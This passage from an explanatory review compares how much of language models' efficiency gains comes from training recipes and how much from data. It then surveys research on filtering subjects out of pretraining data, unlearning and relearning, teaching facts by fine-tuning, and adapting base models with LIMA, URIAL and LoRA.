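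That conclusion holds for scores but not for compute. If the two compute multipliers were independent, their combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But when the experimenters compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Even the upper end of their error range, 1.65× a year, gives only about 20×.

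Two improvements can add up in points and still fall short of multiplying in compute, because scores usually rise more slowly as compute grows. Suppose a new recipe adds 7 points at every budget and new data adds 12:

| Compute (units) | Old recipe, old data | New recipe | New data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 48 | 53 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 67 |
| 4 | 53 | 60 | 65 | 72 |
| 8 | 57 | 64 | 69 | 76 |
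| 16 | 60 | 67 | 72 | 79 |

The old combination needs 16 units of compute to score 60. The new recipe needs 4 units, a multiplier of 4, and the new data needs 2, a multiplier of 8. Together they need one unit, so the joint multiplier is 16, which is less than the product of the separate multipliers, 4 × 8 = 32. The gains in points add exactly in every row, but the old curve is steep at low budgets, where the last few points correspond to only a small saving in compute. Adding points would amount to multiplying compute only if every curve were a straight line with the same slope.

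This may not fully explain the grid. The remaining 12% of the variance includes noise and real interactions, and a single poor result for the newest pair would lower the joint figure. Whatever its cause, the shortfall makes the division of credit depend on the order of the changes. If both multipliers are measured from the 2019 pair, changing the recipe first gives 3.7× and leaves about 4× for the data. Changing the data first gives 12× and leaves 1.25× for the recipe. Data contributes more in both orders, but its lead is much larger when it changes first.

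The experimenters acknowledged the limits of their work. They trained only one model for each cell of the grid, though at least three for each point on the scaling curves. They tuned learning rates at a handful of sizes and extrapolated to the others, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published settings for small models. The largest compute budget was also small. Training the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 25,000 times the grid's maximum, by the common estimate of six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

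The choice of test matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with medical papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters attribute this to the test, OLMES, which consists of questions in ordinary English, where knowledge of patents helps little. A programming test might have ranked the corpora differently.

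### Recipes that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied only recipes, over the longer period from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues (2024) had earlier analyzed published models and estimated the total gain in efficiency over those years at 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain by undoing innovations one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million weights.

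Most of the individual gains were small. A newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, raised efficiency 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding word positions raised it 1.44×. Rescaling the network's values before each attention step instead of after it gave 1.87×. Using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent gave 1.67×, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules changed almost nothing. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, efficiency fell by only 1.33×, although the separate results multiplied to 3.55×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. The parts of the older Transformer worked well together, so reverting only one part of the modern design exaggerates that part's value.

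The large gain came from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. The revised version gives 7.9× and 29× at two levels of loss. To describe the trend, Gundlach and colleagues fitted this curve to each architecture:

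L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could get below, because text is never fully predictable. The constant A sets the height of the curve and α its steepness. They found α = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

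The other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing a compute budget better between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. This correction makes little difference for small models but becomes more important as models grow. It counts as an improvement in the recipe, though a developer needs enough text to follow it.

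Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. They estimate that at this scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gives a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because these gains multiply, they calculate each change's share from logarithms, which add. By this measure, the move to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Adding the Chinchilla correction, the other scale-dependent change, brings the share to 88%.

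These percentages rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the target, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two values of α by 25% either way, keeping the curves anchored to a measured point at 10^16 FLOP, and the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the ranking is more certain than the total. LSTMs have also been tuned far less than Transformers, and might scale better with more careful tuning.

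If the ranking is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from many successive inventions came from just two, whose benefits grew as developers spent more. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the paper's first version, where the total gain was 21,400× along the historical path of rising budgets but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The measured pace also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The series gains 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts advantage as a constant 2×. That constant may be too low, as Forethought cites two later papers, one with an estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other with 20×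 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the advantage grows with compute.

The paper and the grid contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The grid begins in 2019 with GPT-2, already a Transformer, so it misses the largest gain from recipes, which came earlier. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Their 72% and 88% are shares of the gains from recipes and don't measure how recipes compare with data.

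### Filtering helps small models most

The gains from data also depend on scale, but at least for filtering, the dependence seems to run in the opposite direction. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions. The strictest, based on a popular pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of increasing size on each version, repeating the text many times, until the results stopped improving or they reached the limit of their computing power.

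The unfiltered sample gave the worst models at low compute but the best at high compute if the model had at least 330 million weights. A model with 15 million weights showed no sign that it would ever do better on the unfiltered sample than on the loosely filtered ones. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words in random order, and with enough training the 330-million-weight model did better with most of these additions than without them. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, and a large model can apparently learn from that without getting worse at normal sentences. Small models have less spare capacity, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier result that junk text takes up capacity a model could use to store facts.

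This reversal depends on a shortage of text. A strict filter leaves so little that a large model has to be trained on it repeatedly, with diminishing returns. From experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens could give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. Forethought estimates that today's largest training runs use around 10^26 FLOP, so filtering should remain useful for some time.

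The best share of web text to keep when filtering grows with the compute budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) covers more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP on web pages chosen for their similarity to benchmark questions. It reports that small models trained with 10^20 FLOP do best on the top 3% of the text, and it extrapolates beyond its experiments to a best share of 30% at 10^23 FLOP. To match the performance of models trained on the selected pages, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much.

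Those multipliers also show that "better data" can partly mean data that resembles the test. Models trained on text that resembled the evaluation benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. That resemblance doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because models trained on text chosen to resemble 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat models trained on text from the standard filters on the original ones.

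The grid's 12× probably overstates how much a leading developer would gain from the same filtering. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets, run at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed 10× for their own new corpus. The grid also omits kinds of data that might matter more at the frontier, such as text written by paid experts or by other models.

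### Three ways to divide the same seven years

Beren Millidge has argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the 22,000× estimate, calls Millidge's argument the best case for crediting data. Millidge points to the move from raw web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. He also points to developers' spending on data, and Ho notes that one supplier, Surge AI, reportedly had revenue of over $1 billion.

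Ho finds much of this persuasive. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a plausible range of 2× to 50×. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms look too similar to explain such a gain. Training on another model's output might explain some of it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so part of such a gain comes from compute that somebody else has already used.

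He also thinks scale-dependent recipes are important, though he describes the Gundlach paper's method as "heroically extrapolating". He thinks neither explanation fits all the evidence. Capabilities kept rising during a year when training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than a Transformer advantage that requires more compute. But some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very fast progress.

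Byrnes is more sceptical of claims of large gains from algorithms. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have contributed a gain of less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He checks this against the roughly 600-fold fall in cost from GPT-2 to *nanochat*. He tentatively attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to software tuned to the hardware, and 8× to better data.

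*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the view that better data explains the gains. It uses records from a public contest in which entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest holds the data and model size constant, so the improvement comes from the recipe and faster software. Nearly all of that improvement was a reduction in FLOP. Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6× a year since the original GPT-2, or roughly 30× in all. Changes in data, including how much of it developers use and how often they repeat it, add about 10×.

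| Comparison | Recipe | Data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid experiment, 2019–2025 | 3.7× | 12.0× | Controlled training runs, ten easy benchmarks |
| Byrnes, GPT-2 to *nanochat* | 5×, plus 2.5× from hardware-specific software | 8× | Informed guess that fits the fall in cost |
| Gundlach, GPT-2 to the 2026 contest | About 30× | About 10× | Contest records, and replications of GPT-2 |

The recipe's gain is probably smaller than the contest entries suggest. Competitors optimise for one model size and one target, and the contest's founder has acknowledged that some of their tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. They also use newer methods than the OLMo-2 recipe does. The data figure is uncertain too, because OpenAI never published how many passes over the training text it used for GPT-2, and 12 and 20 are both plausible. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held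 fixed, gives a gain of only 2× to 4×. If so, a good part of the "data" gain came from learning to use a large corpus properly, by training on more text and repeating it less.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. The contest and the LSTM comparison both measure loss on a fixed kind of text, where training on cleaner or more educational data may bring little benefit. The grid measures answers to questions, where such data can help a lot. Gundlach accepts that data may well account for most progress on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. Fogelson, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has also warned against reading it as evidence that better data explains the gains. The paper's recipes leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained in the older 22,000× estimate, and he and his colleagues do not claim that data must account for it.

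### What a multiplier leaves out

Compute multipliers compare two training runs that both finish, but much architectural work helps large runs finish at all. The grid's experimenters thought this was its main value. As models grow, gradients can become unstable, a single chip's memory runs out, and thousands of chips lose time waiting for one another. A change that prevents one of these problems might show a multiplier of only 1.05 in a small experiment and still be essential for a large model.

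Gundlach and colleagues ran into the problem when they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with plain gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. They note that newer forms of normalisation and better learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training much more reliable. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. This saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so a multiplier based on FLOP doesn't capture the benefit. Byrnes puts the methods that made long inputs practical in a separate category because he sees no good way to express their value as a multiplier.

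This argument is sound, but it concerns how much compute a developer can use, whereas the grid concerns how good a model a given amount of compute can produce. An architecture that allows a run a thousand times larger contributes a great deal to the finished model, even if most of the measured improvement is counted under "more compute".

### Do different architectures learn the same things?

If architecture mainly determines the cost and feasible size of training, then different architectures trained on the same text should end up with similar abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each model they plotted the loss on general web text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As training proceeds, a model moves along a curve:

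test loss ≈ K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the two kinds of material, and K and κ set the curve's shape. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the models to a clearly different curve, while changing the model size, optimiser settings or input length had almost no effect. Even replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which condenses earlier input into a running summary of fixed size, shifted the curve only slightly.

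The recipe thus largely determines how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss on general text, and the corpus determines how well a model at that loss answers questions. This helps explain why data matters so much in the grid, which measures only question answering. The models trained for this comparison had about 420 million weights, and the comparison also included published models, some of them larger.

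Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied the course of learning in more detail. They trained a set of models called Parc in three architectures: Pythia (a Transformer), Mamba, and RWKV (a modern recurrent network that processes text in sequence but can train in parallel). For each of six seeds, they trained all three architectures on the same passages of OpenWebText in the same order. They saved 73 checkpoints of every model and recorded the probabilities each checkpoint assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences.

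All three architectures passed through the same phases. At first their predictions followed the overall frequency of each word, whatever came before it. Then word frequency mattered less, and the predictions depended more on which words usually follow the preceding four. In the third phase, the balance between these two influences stabilized. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. Larger Transformers trained on other data went through the same phases at different speeds.

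This is good evidence that the text and the task of predicting it shape early learning more than the architecture does, but weaker evidence that architectures are interchangeable. The Parc models had only 130 to 169 million weights and were trained on about 2 billion tokens. After the first few dozen steps, word frequency, familiar word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context explained at least half of the variation in their predictions, so any competent predictor of English would largely agree with them. This agreement could hide large differences on the rarer words whose prediction depends on calculation or on retrieving a detail from much earlier in the text.

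The comparison also covers only designs that compete with the Transformer today. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web corpus, and the LSTMs needed many times more compute to reach the same loss. Architectures can also differ in what they can do once fully trained. In Zhong and Andreas's experiments, the fully trained LSTM had trouble with ten-digit addition.

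## What happens when a subject is removed from the pretraining data?

Comparing models trained on different corpora shows that data matters, but not which text produced which ability, because the corpora differ in many ways. Removing a single subject is a more direct test. Researchers train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without a subject such as medicine, keeping the architecture, training algorithm and number of tokens the same. If the second model is worse at medicine and just as good at everything else, the missing text explains the difference. In experiments on weapons-related text, Anthropic drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Researchers can then train the second model on the missing subject and measure how much text it needs to match the first.

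Anyone can train a model further once its weights are public. Most of this work is meant to help developers find out whether a model pretrained without text on a dangerous subject will still lack that knowledge after further training.

### Biology missing from a 7-billion-weight model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a mid-training mixture rich in science and instructions. They tried to remove knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by experts.

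They compared two filters. The strict one removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The milder one filtered the pretraining text in the same way, but in mid-training it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

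Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which a program computes the model's probability for each answer separately and picks the most probable, so the options never appear side by side.

| | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
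|---|---|---|---|
| Removed biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When each answer was scored separately, the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing, while its average on general tests fell by about half a point. When the options were shown, both filtered models stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. To check whether the filtered model had simply had less practice with such tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on another 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions that excluded the removed biology. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

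The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject through as many as 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times as much as the best methods of suppressing knowledge after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not raise their biology scores either. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 300 million tokens is still a small amount, equal to 0.055% of the text the models had already been trained on.

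### Medicine missing, token by token

Removing whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier marked as medical, about half the tokens had nothing to do with medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. In the masking version of their method, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. In the removal version, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model neither reads it nor learns to predict it.

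They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown, which is the compute multiplier of unfiltered over filtered training at the same medical loss. If a filtered model trained with compute C has a loss of L_f on medical text, and the curve for unfiltered models reaches that loss at compute C_b, then

slowdown = C / C_b

For the largest model, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing medical documents. By this measure, the model trained without medical tokens learned as much medicine as an unfiltered model does with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

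Such large factors come partly from the shape of the curve. If the unfiltered loss follows a power law, L ∝ C^(−α), and L_b is the unfiltered model's loss at the full compute C, then

slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

With α = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a loss 1.4 times as high gives a slowdown of 29, and a loss 2.4 times as high gives more than 6,000. The exact figure of 7,000 is also somewhat uncertain. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when developers scale text and weights together, so one seven-thousandth of the compute corresponds to a model of about 22 million weights, well below the 61 million of the smallest model in the series.

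The exam results don't depend on this calculation. After practice with multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and from the American licensing exam. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities were unchanged, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to the one removed. Their free-form answers were often fluent but badly wrong. For example, the model trained with masking answered a question about how adults usually get botulism with bullying, peer pressure and social media, and a question about how to tell a cold from Covid with text about temperatures below freezing.

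The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, because extra compute improved the filtered models at medicine more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models with up to 5 billion weights and found the same pattern. As models grew, the gap between filtered and full-data models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. The trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

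The size of the effect also depends on how self-contained the subject is. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues left out single themes. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the full-data model did 65% of the way through training, a slowdown by a factor of only about 1.5. Such stories share nearly all their vocabulary and structure with other stories, whereas much of medicine appears only in medical text.

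### Removal before training and suppression after it

The alternative to filtering is to train on everything and then suppress the unwanted knowledge, which is called unlearning. At first this can look more effective. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with knowledge suppressed after training scored even lower on multiple-choice biology questions than filtered models did. Rathi and Radford tested RMU, a method that adjusts a trained model so that its internal vectors for medical text turn into noise while those for other text stay roughly the same. The adjusted model's loss on medical text rose to 10.7, three times that of the model trained without medical tokens.

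The order reversed for the amount of medical text each 1.8-billion-weight model needed to match the unfiltered one again. The token-removal model needed 13 times as much as the RMU model, and the masking model needed three times as much. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much, so how much more durable filtering is than suppression depends heavily on the quality of the filter.

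In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) raise a further doubt about document filtering. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the training text of a model with about 1 billion weights. Training the model on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, then brought its loss on such papers down to the unfiltered model's level. A model trained with token filtering took 230,000 tokens. But so little text cannot cover much of medicine, and neither model had trained specifically on research papers, so much of the fall in loss probably came from adjusting to the prose of journal articles. Loss on a particular kind of text is a weaker sign of knowledge than answers to questions, which may be why document filtering looks so much more fragile here than in the biology experiment.

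Glarou and Jaggi's main result is that intervening during pretraining has a larger effect than intervening afterwards. When they applied RMU to the finished filtered model, the text needed rose by a factor of about 1.5. When they instead interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents, the text needed rose by a factor of 20, to 2.09 million tokens. The model's general loss hardly changed.

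The clearest evidence that suppression leaves knowledge in the weights comes from chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on written records of games. Some models never learned to predict replies to check, where a player must immediately save the king. Others learned the skill and then had it removed. All of them then resumed training with no replies to check among the targets. Models whose skill had been removed by one common method recovered most of it within 12 steps. Their share of legal moves, out of legal moves and moves that leave the king in danger, rose to 81–91%, while the share in models that had never learned the skill changed by less than 3 percentage points. Training without examples of a skill can hardly teach it in 12 steps, so the suppressed models must have retained it.

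When Marosi and Antal restored the missing examples, the never-taught chess models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill and started from the same score. The result was less clear for English grammar, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7 and suppression had not brought the models down to the never-taught level.

These results suggest that an ordinary model spreads its knowledge of a subject through weights that also serve other purposes, so suppressing that knowledge later mostly blocks the model from using it. This fits the view that fine-tuning often makes a shallow change and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Developers can change this by training a model to keep its knowledge of a subject in a known place, which they can then delete. Roland and colleagues added small modules to an 800-million-weight network and trained it to store much of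 what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a separate module for each subject. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject, and the resulting model resisted relearning it about as well as one trained on filtered data.

### What the rest of the corpus teaches

Unlike an untrained network, a model trained without a subject has still learned from the rest of its data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless text. The chess experiments give a partial answer for one narrow skill.

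Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurs. Given a position with the king in check, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The filtered models had evidently learned from other positions what a good move looks like, but they had not learned that check restricts the choice of moves. In a related experiment, a model that received replies to check as input but was never trained to predict them gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

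For this skill, a simple formula describes the effect of removing only some of the examples. If training keeps a fraction f of them, the odds that the model chooses a legal escape over an unsafe move are

odds(f) = f · odds(all) + (1 − f) · odds(none)

where the other two models, trained on all and none of the examples, predict the rest of the text equally well. Suppose the fully taught model has odds of 99 to 1 and the untaught model 1 to 1. Keeping a tenth of the examples gives 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.8, or about 92% legal escapes instead of 99%. A filter that misses a tenth of the material may therefore leave most of a skill in place. The formula also worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-weight model, but for most other skills it was accurate only after Marosi and Antal fitted extra numbers to the data.

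The same experiments help explain why removal seems to become both more and less effective as models improve. The untaught chess model fell further behind the taught one during training, with odds about an eighth as high early on and about a seventieth as high later. Over the same period, it became much quicker to learn the skill once the examples returned. From the best checkpoints, it needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new network would need, or 3% to 7.5% including the steps that restart the optimiser. To test whether the model had just become a faster learner in general, Marosi and Antal taught it a scrambled version of the rule that was equally hard for a new network. This took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true rule, so much of the saving came from what the model already knew about chess.

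Removing most of the documents about a whole subject had a similar effect. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-weight model with only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model, and 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45%. When they continued training it on the full corpus, it closed half the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

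Filtered models can also answer questions about a missing subject when the prompt contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a scientific paper. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. The filtered models could still read a technical passage and draw an answer from it, and lacked only the stored facts. A filter therefore offers little protection when the model can search for the information.

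The evidence that removing a subject removes the capability is much stronger for knowledge than for reasoning. WMDP-Bio mainly tests facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise information but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier selects text about medicine, which may differ from the text that makes a model better at medicine. The chess and Rust experiments come closer to testing a skill, and in both cases the models learned a good part of it from the rest of the corpus. None of these experiments removed anything as general as the ability to follow an argument, which a model could learn from text on almost any subject.

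### Adding facts by fine-tuning

If pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, teaching it new facts afterwards should be difficult, at least with the small sets of questions and answers that developers use for fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of fine-tuning examples whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. Its tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, rose in proportion to the number of new facts it learned. The study concludes that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

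Later work has mostly tried to explain the side effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations, both of which could be true. One is that a model responds to unfamiliar questions in the way it learned to during fine-tuning. If those responses were confident statements, it will answer confidently whether or not it knows. The other is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so they appear where they don't belong. One practical consequence, according to *Gradual Learning* (2024), is that fine-tuning on facts a model probably already knows gives better test scores than fine-tuning on all the available facts.

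Too little repetition is a more plausible obstacle than lack of room in the weights. A typical fine-tuning set states each fact only a few times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 appearances. Lack of room is unlikely to be the main obstacle because the adapters that Tan and colleagues added to a pretrained network readily memorised random strings. Training on a larger scale after pretraining can teach a subject well. Marosi and Antal continued training their Rust-deprived model on the full corpus, for 13% as many tokens as it had already been trained on, and the share of its programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%. At that point, the share was 41% for the model that had been trained on Rust from the start.

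## How little does it take to adapt a pretrained model?

A model must see a new fact many times before its weights store it, but turning a base model into an assistant takes much less data. Since 2023, researchers have done this with a thousand examples or with a prompt of about 700 words. They have also raised mathematics scores by training a handful of parameters. Many of them see these results as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later tuning selects a format.

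### A thousand examples, then none

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote another 200 themselves, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned a base model from Meta's LLaMA family on these 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, and called the result LIMA. People then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples.

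Zhou and colleagues gave a smaller LLaMA model up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind, but ChatGPT's grades for its answers stayed level. LIMA's training set contained no conversations longer than one question and answer, and the model often lost track of longer ones. After they added 30 longer conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. They took such a large improvement from so few examples as a sign that the model had learned to converse in pretraining.

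Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, adapted base models without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens in front of every question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers, one of which gently declines to help hurt a friend. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' answers to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the official chat version. The weaker 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 4.33, up from 2.90 with a plain question-and-answer template but below its chat version's 4.47.

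Lin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words. They let the chat version of Llama 2 write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. On average, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", which set the tone or structure of a reply.

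However, the number of changed tokens does not measure their importance. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a chat model works out the cost of some pastries, correctly adding 204, 160 and 330 to get $694. Given the same working, the base model would have written an 8 in place of the 6. Nearly all the other changed tokens in that answer affect only the phrasing, but the 8 would have made the answer wrong.

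Later tests confirmed the small-data results for tone and format, but much less so for mathematics. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the first model solved 14.7% of the problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the same judging instructions as the LIMA study, preferred the first model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the second model's in 0.24%. A judge that looks for a pleasant, complete reply can evidently overlook a wrong result, which weakens LIMA's original evidence wherever correctness matters. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in mathematics when they applied both methods to Llama 2:

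| GSM8K accuracy | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Official chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% |

LIMA's examples also made the smaller model more willing to answer harmful requests. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.29 for the URIAL prompt and 1.00 for the chat version. Lin and colleagues had already warned that tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that carry out tasks.

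### A handful of weights

LIMA is evidence from few examples, and URIAL is evidence from a prompt alone. Researchers have also adapted models by training very few numbers. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes every weight matrix W of the pretrained model and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

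If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. LoRA trains only A and B, which together have r(d + k) numbers, instead of the d × k numbers in W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one.

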